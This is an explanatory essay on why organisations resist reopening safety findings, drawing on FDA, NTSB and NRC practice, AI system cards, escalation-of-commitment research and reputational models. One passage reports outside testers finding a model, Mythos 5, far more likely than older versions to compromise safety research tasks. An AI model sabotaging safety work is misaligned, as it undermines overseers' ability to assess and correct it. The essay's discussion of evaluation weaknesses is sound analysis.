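# How Organisations Respond to Requests to Reopen Their Own Safety Findings

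## What a safety finding is and what reopening one involves

A *safety finding* is a recorded conclusion, used to make a decision, that something is safe enough or that an accident had a certain cause. Regulators, accident investigators and companies that make hazardous products make these findings and act on them. *Reopening* a finding means examining a closed finding again and possibly changing it. Outsiders, employees and regulators sometimes ask for this, and the organisation that made the finding usually has some say in whether it happens.

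### Three findings

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Development & Approval Process* explains that approving a drug means judging that its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended patients. It does not mean that the drug is harmless. The judgement depends on the alternatives. For a fatal disease with no other treatment, reviewers may accept a risk that they would reject for a milder disease. They generally expect two well-designed trials, and the agency concedes that members of one review team can disagree about the same data. An approval can therefore turn out wrong because the trials missed a danger, or go out of date because a better treatment has arrived. Under FDA guidance, the agency also weighs benefits against risks in the same way for some decisions after approval.

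An accident board makes findings about past events. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and officially determines its "probable cause", often with recommendations for preventing future accidents. Its investigations establish facts and do not settle anyone's rights or liabilities, according to the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Transportation* (2015), which cite a federal appeals court. US law bars litigants from using the Board's accident reports in suits for damages, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2012). The finding still matters because the recommendations follow from it. The Board can also change a finding. After a petition, it revised both its findings and its probable cause for the 2018 crash of a Cessna Citation near Memphis, Indiana, as the legal publisher JD Supra reported.

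The third example dates from July 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concluded in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5 does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model would cross it if it could stand in for the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic released Opus 5 with the same class of protections against such misuse as its predecessor. If it had concluded that Opus 5 crossed the threshold, it would have had to justify those protections differently.

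### System cards and evaluation runs

A *system card* is the document in which an AI developer reports a model's tests and the safety conclusions it draws from them. Anthropic publishes one with each model release, and the card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself, so the company that wants to sell the model also produced most of the evidence on whether it should be sold. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes in-house testing as the usual arrangement at the large developers.

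That evidence consists largely of *evaluation runs*. A run is one attempt by a model at one test task, together with a record of what the model wrote, which tools it used and whether it succeeded. A test score summarises many runs, and the method of summarising can affect the score as much as the model does. A model that solves a task in one run out of ten scores 10 percent on single attempts. If the testers allow ten independent attempts and count any success, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

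This has happened in practice. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) describes how Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. He also says that outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better prompting and tools, and the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Meta's model still turned out not to be dangerous, so Meta had reached a correct conclusion on bad grounds. The same may be true whenever an organisation reports that it looked again and the finding held. Anthropic itself wrote in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", in a passage quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

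AI safety findings also depend on one another. Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low "alignment risk", roughly the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5 and judged it no more capable overall, so it rated that model's risk very low too. Relying on the earlier assessment is sensible, but any error in it would carry over to the Opus 5 assessment, and a reviewer who reopened only the newer one could miss it.

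An organisation can correct a system card without reopening a finding. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed "low" alignment risk to "very low" in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to match the body of the document, but did not change the underlying assessment.

### What happens to a request

A request starts when an outsider, an employee or a regulator doubts a finding, or when a new incident occurs that the finding cannot explain. The organisation then accepts or refuses the request. If it accepts, reviewers re-examine the evidence, and the organisation keeps or changes the finding, acts on the result and makes it public. An organisation that does not want to look again can stall at any of these stages, and it seldom has to refuse outright.

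Not responding is the easiest option for an organisation, because the old finding stays in force while a request waits. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Oystershell Alliance v. NRC* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had acted lawfully when it authorised a power plant to run at full power with two motions to reopen still pending. A delay can therefore have the same practical effect as a refusal for as long as it lasts, though the ruling is not evidence that the NRC was stalling.

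A request can also go unanswered because nobody clearly has the power to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit organisation grades AI companies, criticises developers' safety frameworks for sometimes failing to make clear who has the authority to decide. According to the index, it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

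Once somebody takes up the request, much depends on what counts as "new evidence". A narrow definition includes only facts that arose after the finding closed, which excludes a fresh analysis of old data or a document that sat unread in the files. It could also have excluded the reasoning behind DeepMind's recalculated score, since an outsider who made the same point about counting attempts would have brought a strong argument but perhaps no new data. Formal rules differ. The NTSB's *Petitions for reconsideration or modification of report* allow a petitioner to show either new evidence or an error in the findings, whereas the NRC's rule, in the eCFR's *Motions to reopen* (2004), requires proof that the evidence would probably have led to a materially different result.

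The second kind of requirement assumes that the requester knows what would have changed the result. For AI models, requesters often don't know this. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers publish scores without saying which scores would have led them to the opposite conclusion. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats, but did not say what result would show that they had reached that point.

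An organisation can also grant a review but limit its scope, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did in a dispute over train fares that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *I. C. C. v. Jersey City* (1944). The Commission had allowed a railroad to charge more, and the federal Price Administrator, whose job was to hold down wartime inflation, wanted the whole case heard again. The Commission let him cross-examine witnesses and offer evidence at a further hearing on changes to the fare, but it refused the wider inquiry because nothing he had offered gave it reason to think it would alter its findings. The Court upheld the refusal.

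The Commission may well have been right, since it estimated the effect of the increase at no more than about 12 cents a week per passenger. But it was predicting the outcome of a hearing it had declined to hold on its own decision, and any organisation can make the same prediction, even one that is wrong.

Resistance is hardest to recognise when an organisation changes its practice but not its finding. Suppose a manufacturer receives a warning about a valve it has certified as safe. It ships a better valve to every customer but leaves the certification report unchanged. The customers are safer, which is an important benefit. But engineers who use the old report to design the next valve inherit its mistake, as does a regulator who relies on the report elsewhere.

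A quiet change of practice does not always hide an error. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, hardened its model-testing environments and temporarily stopped running many tests that gave models internet access. Every earlier conclusion may still hold despite those incidents, but somebody has to check, even with the new precautions in place.

Even a changed finding has little effect if nobody acts on it or hears of it. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a promising drug for a serious condition can reach patients on early evidence, but the company must run further trials. If those trials fail to confirm the benefit, the FDA may withdraw the approval, but it doesn't have to. Readers can also miss a finding that has been published. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, objected to how Anthropic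 had presented an unfavourable result. Outside testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published the result, but under a headline the researchers considered reassuring. This was a new finding, but a company could bury a correction to an old one in the same way.

### Why some refusals are right

Organisations still cannot look again every time, and the Supreme Court explained why in the fare case. Careful deliberation takes time, so something new always happens between the day a record closes and the day the decision comes out. If every new fact gave the losing side a right to another hearing, no decision would ever become final, and the side that benefits from delay would have a strong incentive to keep finding new facts. Courts had therefore left rehearing to the agency's discretion. The majority could find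 only one case in which the Court had overruled a commission for refusing a rehearing on a stale record. In that case, the record had closed in September 1928, and by the time the railroads petitioned in February 1931, their annual net operating income had fallen more than $100 million below its recent average.

People outside the agency also benefit when findings are final. A hospital cannot plan treatment around a drug whose approval is permanently in question, and an investigator who re-examines an old crash has less time for recent ones.

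Justice Douglas, dissenting in the fare case, argued that the Commission had kept applying peacetime standards after Congress told it to take account of the war, and that the majority's deference let it do so. His objection applies more strongly to safety, because a death, unlike an excessive fare, cannot be corrected later. The rules for safety bodies make some allowance for this. The NRC's rule permits a late request on an "exceptionally grave issue", and under the NTSB's regulations, as quoted by JD Supra, the Board "never officially closes an investigation".

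### When the public gains from reopening

A simple test separates the refusals that serve the public from those that do not. Reopen when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the finding is wrong, given everything known so far, including the request itself; *H* is the harm that a correction would avert; and *C* is the cost of the review.

Suppose, for example, that a finding has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, that a correction would avert $500 million of harm, and that a review costs $2 million. The expected benefit of the review is $10 million (0.02 × $500 million), five times its cost. The public gains from reopening the finding even though it is 98 percent likely to be right. An official who refuses by saying "we remain confident in our conclusion" may therefore be telling the truth but giving a bad reason.

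If the probability is only 0.2 percent, the expected benefit drops to $1 million, half the cost of the review, and the refusal is correct. The review is worth its cost when the probability is above *C*/*H*, which is 0.4 percent here.

*H* covers only harm that a correction can still prevent, so a wrong finding about a product that nobody uses any more may not be worth revisiting. The test also assumes that a review will catch any error. If the reviewers would catch an error only 15 percent of the time, the expected benefit in the first example shrinks from $10 million to $1.5 million, which is less than the review would cost. In that case, it may make more sense to find better reviewers than to forgo the review. A review can also overturn a correct finding and take a useful drug from the people who need it. A fuller calculation would subtract the expected harm from such mistakes.

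The test also shows why organisations need a way to sort requests. If an organisation received a thousand requests, each with a 0.2 percent chance of being right and the same stakes as before, reviewing them all in full would cost $2 billion and find, on average, two errors worth $1 billion in total. If a first reading cost $20,000 per request and narrowed the thousand to fifty that still contained both errors, the readings would cost $20 million and the fifty full reviews $100 million. The organisation would then get the same $1 billion benefit for $120 million. It is therefore often right to refuse a full review, but much harder to justify refusing to read the request.

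AI developers already reason this way about testing. Anthropic states that it may omit laborious studies for some models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the studies are unlikely to change the risk assessment. These include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This reasoning is sound if the estimate of *p* is sound, but the organisation whose finding is in doubt usually supplies that estimate.

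The organisation also faces a different calculation. Suppose that the finding is wrong, that admitting this now would cost the organisation $60 million in lawsuits, lost sales and damaged reputation, and that being exposed later would cost it $300 million. If the *exposure probability*, the chance that the error becomes public without an admission, is 10 percent, silence has an expected cost of $30 million and is cheaper. Above 20 percent, admission is cheaper. The $500 million of harm to other people affects this calculation only if it makes exposure more likely or more expensive. An organisation that suspects it is in this position has a reason not to review the finding, because a review might uncover an error that the organisation would then have to admit or conceal.

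Real organisations are not this calculating, and many of the people in them sincerely believe the finding they are defending. The questions to answer are why an organisation's own judgement departs from the public-interest test and what brings the two closer together.

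## Why decision-makers hold to a finding they made: escalation of commitment

People who defend a mistaken finding often believe it, and part of the reason may be that they made it. *Escalation of commitment* means holding to a course of action, or investing further in it, after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists have studied it mostly through experiments in which a manager decides whether to put more money into a failing project. Studies of banks offer a closer parallel to safety findings, because a bank has to decide whether to admit in writing that a loan it once judged sound has gone bad.

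### Staw's experiment

Much of this research goes back to Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist then at Northwestern University. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play the chief financial officer of a company with falling income. The company could spend $10 million developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. The participants then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two however they liked.

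Staw divided participants into four groups by varying who chose the first division and how it performed afterwards. Some participants chose the division themselves, while others read that a different financial officer had chosen it. In each case, some then learned that the chosen division had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and the rest learned the opposite.

Among participants who got bad news, those who had made the first choice gave the failing division significantly more of the new money than those who had inherited the choice. Among those who got good news, responsibility for the choice made no significant difference. If people simply rated their own choices more highly, they should have favoured them after good news too. Staw concluded that the participants who gave more after bad news were trying to justify a decision that had turned out badly.

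The evidence of bias in the experiment is the difference in spending between two groups that saw the same results. Who had made the earlier decision was no reason to spend differently. The experiment does not show that the group responsible for that decision gave the failing division too much, because the case had no correct answer and a struggling division may need money more than a healthy one.

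### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) ran the same case, translated into Polish, with 365 people. Participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones, and who had made the first choice had no detectable effect. The researchers did not find Staw's interaction either (p = 0.70, when the usual threshold is 0.05). Only 40 people split the money evenly, which might have been a sign of low motivation, and removing them barely changed the results.

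This failure is serious, but less decisive than it looks from the sample size. Białek and colleagues calculated that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between groups as small as 0.26 standard deviations, but that figure applies to a comparison of all participants. Staw's effect appeared only among people who got bad news. They made up about half the sample, and among them the smallest difference the researchers could detect with the same probability was about 0.37 standard deviations.

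Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw had asked the responsible participants to write a short justification of their first choice. They dropped it because writing about something also makes people remember it better, which could make the result harder to interpret. But if people escalate to justify themselves, writing down their reasons may be part of what makes them do it. The omitted step is also the one that most resembles a safety finding, since regulators and accident boards have to write down why they reached their conclusions.

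The rest of the record is mixed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, observed no escalation, but they used only Staw's condition with personal responsibility and bad news, so they could not compare responsible people with others. Białek and colleagues list one earlier experiment that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that failed to find it in marketing, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish experiment as a failed replication and a second attempt, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports partial support for Staw from a preregistered experiment,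 in which the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data.

Personal responsibility for a finding probably makes some people hold to it in some circumstances. But the effect is much less dependable than its fame suggests, and it can't be assumed to be the reason a particular official is resisting a review.

### Money already spent

The evidence is better for a simpler tendency, the sunk-cost effect. *Sunk costs* are money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered, and people show the effect when they carry on with something because of those costs. Someone who has paid for a theatre ticket may go to the play even though a friend has invited them to a dinner they would enjoy more. The play is not failing, and the person has no earlier mistake to defend. The sunk-cost effect can therefore occur without escalation, though it can also help cause it.

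Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 measurements of the sunk-cost effect and found an average of 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average was 0.44, which they describe as moderate. They estimated that 148 further results showing no effect would bring the overall average down to 0.2. But the results varied far more than chance would explain. Familiarity with economics did not reliably protect people from the effect. In project decisions, the effect was larger when a long time had passed between the first decision and the next.

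Safety findings often involve large sunk costs. A company may have spent years on the trials that supported a drug's approval. That cost has no bearing on whether the approval is right, but expensive trials usually produce more evidence than cheap ones, so an official could easily mistake the expense for a reason to trust the result. Much of the cost of a review is staff time, however, and Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, found that sunk cost effects replicated less consistently for time than for money.

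Sunk costs are also only one of many influences on escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) statistically pooled many studies in a meta-analysis to compare the influences and theories that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. Roth and colleagues cite it for the view that people also escalate to justify an earlier decision and to avoid appearing wasteful.

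### Self-justification and prospect theory

Staw explained escalation as self-justification. People like to think of themselves as competent, and a bad result threatens that belief. They can protect it by deciding that the setback is temporary and backing the same choice again, which also gives the choice another chance to succeed. If it fails again, they have even more to justify. Staw later treated self-justification as one cause among several, and *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) described the determinants as "complex and often conflicting".

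The main rival explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who is already losing may therefore risk a larger loss for a chance to get back to the starting position, rather than accept a smaller, certain loss. Whyte (1993), in *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, applied this to groups as well as individuals, using six scenarios in which a lot of money had gone into a failing course of action and spending more would probably make things worse but might turn them around. This explanation doesn't require guilt or wounded pride, and it can apply to committees, which often make safety findings.

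This preference could keep an organisation from reopening a finding. In the previous section's example, admitting an error would cost $60 million and being exposed would cost $300 million, so admission was cheaper on average if the chance of exposure was above 20 percent. If the chance is 30 percent but the managers' sense of loss grows only with the square root of the money, the certain loss feels like 7.7 units (√60) and the gamble feels like 5.2 units (0.3 × √300), so they stay silent. They would prefer admission only if the chance of exposure was above about 45 percent.

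A square root exaggerates the effect. If the sense of loss grows with the amount lost, raised to the power 0.88, the threshold moves only from 20 percent to about 24 percent.

The reference point may matter more. Suppose the managers already think of the $300 million as lost, perhaps because a journalist has the documents and is likely to publish. Admission now looks like a certain gain of $240 million, while silence looks like a 70 percent chance of gaining $300 million. If the same square-root rule applies to gains, admission feels like 15.5 units and silence like 12.1, so they admit the error, even though the sums and probabilities are the same as before.

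Researchers can test self-justification against prospect theory by changing either who decides or how they describe the choice. If self-justification is the cause, a person who did not make the first decision should be less inclined to persist, however researchers word the problem. If prospect theory is right, anyone who sees the choice as one between losses should be inclined to persist, and describing the same outcomes as gains should reduce that inclination. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, removed differences in framing between their conditions and found that prospect theory predicted people's choices better, at least in the financial setting they used.

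Other experiments suggest that self-image still affects escalation. *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalating commitment* (2008) reports that people escalated less if they had high self-esteem or had first affirmed a value important to them. They also escalated less after affirming an unrelated trait, such as creativity, but more after affirming their ability to make decisions. An organisation that reassures a nervous review team by praising its judgement could therefore make the team less willing to change its mind.

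A third possibility is that people feel bound by effort even when it was somebody else's. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports experiments in which participants persisted more after a partner had invested effort, and also when they believed the partner could see their decisions. Self-justification does not easily explain the first result, since the participants had no effort of their own to defend. If the same happens at work, a new head of department may feel some loyalty to a finding that a colleague spent years on.

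### Banks and their bad loans

Experiments put people in invented situations, usually for less than an hour, while banks provide evidence from decisions involving real careers and real money. When a bank expects that some loans will not be repaid, it sets money aside in its accounts, called a provision for loan losses. When it gives up on a loan, it writes it off. Both steps amount to admitting that an earlier judgement turned out badly, and executives have some discretion over when to take them.

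Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. They expected banks to recognise problem loans more readily after senior managers left, because the newcomers would have no personal stake in those loans. Executive turnover did predict larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs. The researchers also tested whether bad loans were driving executives out, and found that provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover.

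That second test makes the result more convincing, but it does not show why newcomers behave differently. A board might suspect that the loans are bad before they appear in the accounts, and replace the executive to deal with them. New executives also have a selfish reason to act quickly, because they can blame early losses on their predecessors and take credit for any recovery. In that case, changing the decision-maker makes bad loans easier to admit, but may have little effect on how objectively anyone sees the evidence. The bank still recognises its bad loans sooner, but an executive who benefits from finding old mistakes may also write off loans that would have recovered.

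The result also doesn't show which of the two psychological explanations is right. Staw's account requires a past decision to justify, and a newcomer has none. But a newcomer may also start from a new reference point and so not feel the old losses as losses.

Closeness to the borrower may also matter. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* reports that small Texas banks held on to bad loans more in less populous counties between 1994 and 2002. Small banks often lend to people because they have known them for a long time, which can give the bank useful information about a borrower but also make it harder to give up on one. A regulator that has supervised the same few companies for decades may be in a similar position.

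### When the remedy discourages bad ratings

If people hold to their own decisions, an organisation can give the next decision to somebody else. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that used this approach. Its lending officers rated each borrower's risk. When a rating was poor, the bank monitored the officer more closely and could give the decision to someone else. Both measures reduced escalation, but some officers resisted lowering the ratings of borrowers whose condition had worsened, and increased their commitment to those borrowers. McNamara and colleagues called this "intervention avoidance".

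An officer might avoid lowering a rating because doing so would bring in a supervisor, might mean losing the client, and could leave a record that the officer had misjudged the loan. If the rating stays the same, the borrower may recover before anyone notices. But the bank relied on the rating to find out which loans needed attention, so the officers most attached to a bad loan could keep it away from the people who were supposed to take it over.

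Suppose 100 loans have deteriorated. Without the policy, officers report 80 of them by lowering the loans' ratings, and the bank handles half of those, or 40, well. With the policy, it handles three-quarters of reported loans well. If officers still report 60 loans, the bank handles 45 well and is better off. If they report only 40, it handles 30 well, and the policy has done harm. In both cases, the bank handles a larger share of the reported loans well than before, so a manager who looked only at those loans would conclude that the policy was working.

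A safety organisation could create the same problem by sending every doubtful finding to a separate review office. Engineers who expected to lose control of their work might stop recording doubts. The organisation can reduce this risk by choosing some findings for review at random or by age, so that a review does not depend on the original team reporting its doubts. It can also let other people trigger a review, such as an outside expert or a colleague in a different department. Neither approach removes the incentive to hide a problem, but both make hiding it less likely to succeed.

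### From investments to safety findings

Of this evidence, the bank studies apply best to safety findings. A risk rating is a recorded judgement that a loan is safe enough, and the bank bases decisions on it. Lowering the rating or writing off the loan changes that judgement. Banks have a strong reason to correct a bad rating, because they lose their own money when they lend more to someone who cannot repay. When a safety finding is wrong, most of the harm falls on patients, passengers or neighbours. If banks are slow to recognise errors that cost them money, safety organisations may well be slower, although many people who work in safety care more about lives than bankers do about loans.

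The investment experiments apply less well to safety findings. Persisting in Staw's case meant spending money, while persisting with a safety finding usually means leaving it alone. Białek and colleagues mention research that attributes some escalation to an urge to do something after bad news. That urge could lead people in an investment experiment to spend more on the failing project, but it might lead people in a safety organisation to open a review of their finding.

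Safety organisations also get much less clear feedback than Staw's participants, who saw a table of losses. A regulator that has wrongly approved a reactor may see years of normal operation, because serious accidents are rare even at an unsafe plant. When a warning comes, it is often a single incident that people can explain in several ways. This gives a team more room to interpret the evidence in its own favour, but also makes it harder for an outsider to tell bias from honest disagreement.

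Past mistakes can also affect escalation. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one. An agency that once withdrew a good drug may react differently to a new warning from one that once left a dangerous drug on sale. Public opinion adds pressure to persist, and Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, found that people trust decision-makers more when they do.

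### When holding on is reasonable

Decision-makers are sometimes right to hold to a finding. They may know things that a critic does not, including which objections they have already considered and rejected. One bad result is also weak evidence against a decision that was sensible given what was known at the time. A drug that causes a rare reaction in one patient may still benefit thousands of others. Newcomers who replace the original team may also miss something that it learned from hard experience.

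But a safety organisation can continue to believe a finding while agreeing to re-examine it, a distinction the investment experiments do not make. In the previous section's first example, a review was worthwhile if the finding had more than a 0.4 percent chance of being wrong. Suppose that the chance was 0.2 percent until a complaint arrived, and that such a complaint is four times as likely to arrive when a finding is wrong as when it is right. By Bayes' rule, the complaint multiplies the odds of error by four, which raises the probability to about 0.8 percent. The team should remain more than 99 percent confident in its finding, but it should also reopen it because the probability of error is now above the 0.4 percent threshold.

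Teams are likely to judge the strength of a complaint more fairly if they have decided beforehand what evidence would make them reconsider. Before a drug goes on sale, for instance, its reviewers can write down how many cases of liver damage would make them look again. They could still argue about whether a particular case counts, but everyone would see if they raised the number after the cases came in. Stein-Perlman's complaint that AI developers do not say which test scores would change their conclusions is partly about this. A developer that names the score only after seeing the result can always choose one that leaves its finding intact, and may do so without noticing.

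## Reputation and legal exposure: what a reversal costs the organisation

An organisation may refuse to reopen a finding even if nobody in it is biased. When it reverses a finding, outsiders learn that it made a mistake, and they may trust it less or use the admission against it in court. So officials can have a reason to leave a finding alone even when they privately accept that it is wrong.

### Why a reversal can look like incompetence

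In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) try to explain escalation without relying on psychology. They begin with a manager who buys expensive equipment and soon learns that he could save money by switching to different equipment that does the same job. He refuses, saying that he doesn't want to waste the investment. Their model suggests another motive: switching would reveal his lack of foresight.

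In the model, a manager chooses between two projects, only one of which suits the conditions ahead. Talented managers are more likely to foresee those conditions. A manager who fails to foresee them picks a project at random and learns what they are when the work is partly done. If he picked the wrong project, he can switch at a cost, which in the model is worth paying. Only he knows what he learned and when. Other firms see which projects he ran and whether they made money, and use this to decide what to offer him.

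A manager who foresaw the conditions never needs to switch. A switch therefore proves that he found out late. Untalented managers find out late more often, so other firms lower their opinion of him and offer him less. If he stays with the wrong project, they can't be sure that he made a mistake. He switches if

(*x*ₕ − *x*ₗ)(*P*ₘ − *P*ᵤ) − *C* > *F*

where *x*ₕ and *x*ₗ are the high and low returns a project can bring, *P*ₘ and *P*ᵤ are the chances of a high return from the right and wrong projects, *C* is the cost of switching, and *F* is the future pay he expects to lose by switching. *F* depends partly on how other managers behave. If many of them hide their mistakes, firms are less impressed by a manager who stays on course, so hiding gains him less. When the two sides of the inequality are close, managers hide some of their mistakes but not all of them.

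A manager who stays with the wrong project ends up with a better reputation than one who switches, even when staying brings a low return and switching brings a high one, because the right project sometimes fails too.

The problem disappears if other firms see everything the manager sees, because they would already know that he had found out late and would learn nothing more from his switching. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which unequal information was a key factor in when people escalated. Employers could also promise to ignore what a switch reveals, but Kanodia and colleagues doubt that any firm would keep such a promise indefinitely.

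Their model offers another explanation for some apparent sunk-cost effects. In a longer project, the later a manager discovers his mistake, the less talented he looks and the more he has already spent. If he continues the project, an observer might think he is doing so because of the money already spent, when in fact he is protecting his reputation.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes investment decisions over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his information, because a bold decision suggests that he knows something. Later he becomes unwilling to change course when he learns something new, because a large change would suggest that he knew little before. A new safety agency might likewise state its first findings too confidently and then find it harder to retract them.

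### A worked example

Suppose competent agencies err in 5 percent of their findings and incompetent ones in 30 percent, and outsiders think there is an 80 percent chance that a particular agency is competent. The agency then admits that one of its findings was wrong. The probability that an agency is competent and errs is 0.04 (0.80 × 0.05), and the probability that it is incompetent and errs is 0.06 (0.20 × 0.30). By Bayes' rule, the probability that this agency is competent falls from 80 percent to 40 percent (0.04/(0.04 + 0.06)).

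Suppose also that being exposed after refusing to reopen the finding would lower that probability to 0.10, because outsiders would hold both the error and the refusal against the agency. They would arrive at 0.10 if they thought that, after an error, incompetent agencies were six times as likely as competent ones to refuse. Admission then costs the agency 0.40 in reputation and exposure costs it 0.70. If *q* is the exposure probability, refusing has an expected cost of 0.70*q*, so resistance pays when

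*q* < 0.40/0.70 ≈ 0.57

An agency that cares only about its reputation will therefore resist unless it thinks the chance of exposure is above about 57 percent.

The probability that the finding is wrong does not affect this threshold. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it erred, and a review would certainly reveal any error. The expected reputational loss is 0.02 × 0.40 from a review and 0.02 × 0.70*q* from refusing, so the 0.02 cancels out when the two are compared. A strong complaint makes a review more valuable to the public, but it changes this agency's decision only if it also makes exposure more likely.

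Judging admissions more gently can lower the threshold further than judging concealment more harshly. If an admission lowered the probability of competence to 0.60 instead of 0.40, the threshold would fall to about 29 percent. Even if exposure of a hidden error reduced the agency's reputation to zero, the threshold would only fall to 50 percent.

Disclosure duties, whistleblowers and outside review can each raise the chance that an error is exposed. Suppose each would reveal an error 25 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two would reveal it 44 percent of the time, and all three 58 percent of the time, just enough to make admission the better choice. In practice, a whistleblower and an outside reviewer may depend on the same files, so an agency could block both by locking those files away.

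The damage also depends on the agency's starting reputation. If outsiders were 99 percent sure that it was competent, one admitted error would lower their confidence only to about 94 percent. A very trusted agency can therefore admit an occasional mistake without losing much trust, and an agency that nobody trusts has little to lose. With these error rates, the drop is largest for an agency that outsiders think is about 71 percent likely to be competent.

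The model leaves out the delay before exposure. If exposure would come ten years later, and officials discount a loss by 5 percent for each year of delay, the threshold rises from 57 percent to about 95 percent. Officials who expect to retire first may not count the loss at all. The model also leaves out any concern officials have for the people a wrong finding could hurt, which for many of them is the main reason to look again. It assumes that outsiders think no less of an agency for refusing a request, or for opening a review that confirms the finding. It also treats reputation as a single number, although an agency may depend on groups that want different things from it.

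### The FDA's reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA became powerful by cultivating its reputation with the public, Congress, scientists and the drug industry. A former FDA employee who reviewed the book in Asterisk describes three kinds of power in Carpenter's account. The FDA can order companies to take actions such as recalling a product, it can keep drugs off the market, and it shapes the concepts that drug developers use, including what counts as "safety" and "efficacy". The agency's founding laws do not explicitly grant this last power, so it depends especially on others accepting the agency's judgement.

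The FDA's reputation grew stronger after Frances Kelsey, one of its medical officers, declined to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries. A Senate subcommittee leaked the details to a *Washington Post* reporter, whose July 1962 article made her a national heroine. By October, Congress had given the FDA authority to judge drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety.

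A reputation for approving the right drugs can also make an agency reluctant to revisit its approvals. Carpenter (2006) argued in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* that this caused a lasting conflict between those who approve drugs and those who monitor them afterwards. The office that approved new drugs also had legal authority over them once they were on sale, although it had the least reputational incentive to question its own decisions.

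Carpenter's evidence comes partly from people inside the FDA. John Nestor, a medical reviewer, told Congress in 1963 that the agency discouraged its reviewers from reopening past approvals. In 2004 David Graham, who also worked there, testified that the division that approves a drug "regards it as its own child" and is often the greatest obstacle to dealing with safety problems. Carpenter concedes that the effect of reputation is "certainly difficult to prove". The testimony shows that some insiders saw resistance to revisiting approved drugs, but Graham's comparison suggests emotional attachment at least as much as fear for the agency's reputation.

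The FDA also had weak powers over drugs already on sale. By September 2004, companies had promised 1,191 studies of approved drugs and had not started 68 percent of them. According to Carpenter, the FDA could not fine a company for this or restrict its advertising. It could only suspend the drug's approval, which would also take the drug away from patients. An agency in that position has less reason to look for a problem, because if it found one, it would have to either reverse itself completely or do little. Congress strengthened these powers in 2007, allowing the FDA to require some studies after approval and to seek fines from companies that did not carry them out.

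Failing to act can damage a reputation too. In September 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, and critics blamed the FDA for responding slowly to evidence that the drug caused heart attacks and strokes. According to the review in Asterisk, the share of Americans who said the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent by 2006. The poll cannot show how much of the fall was due to Vioxx, and the reviewer thinks the agency's longer decline mostly reflects a wider loss of trust in institutions. Public trust also fell sharply after the FDA authorised Covid vaccines, which the reviewer considers one of its greatest successes. Contrary to the Bayesian model's assumption, the public evidently judges the agency by more than its record.

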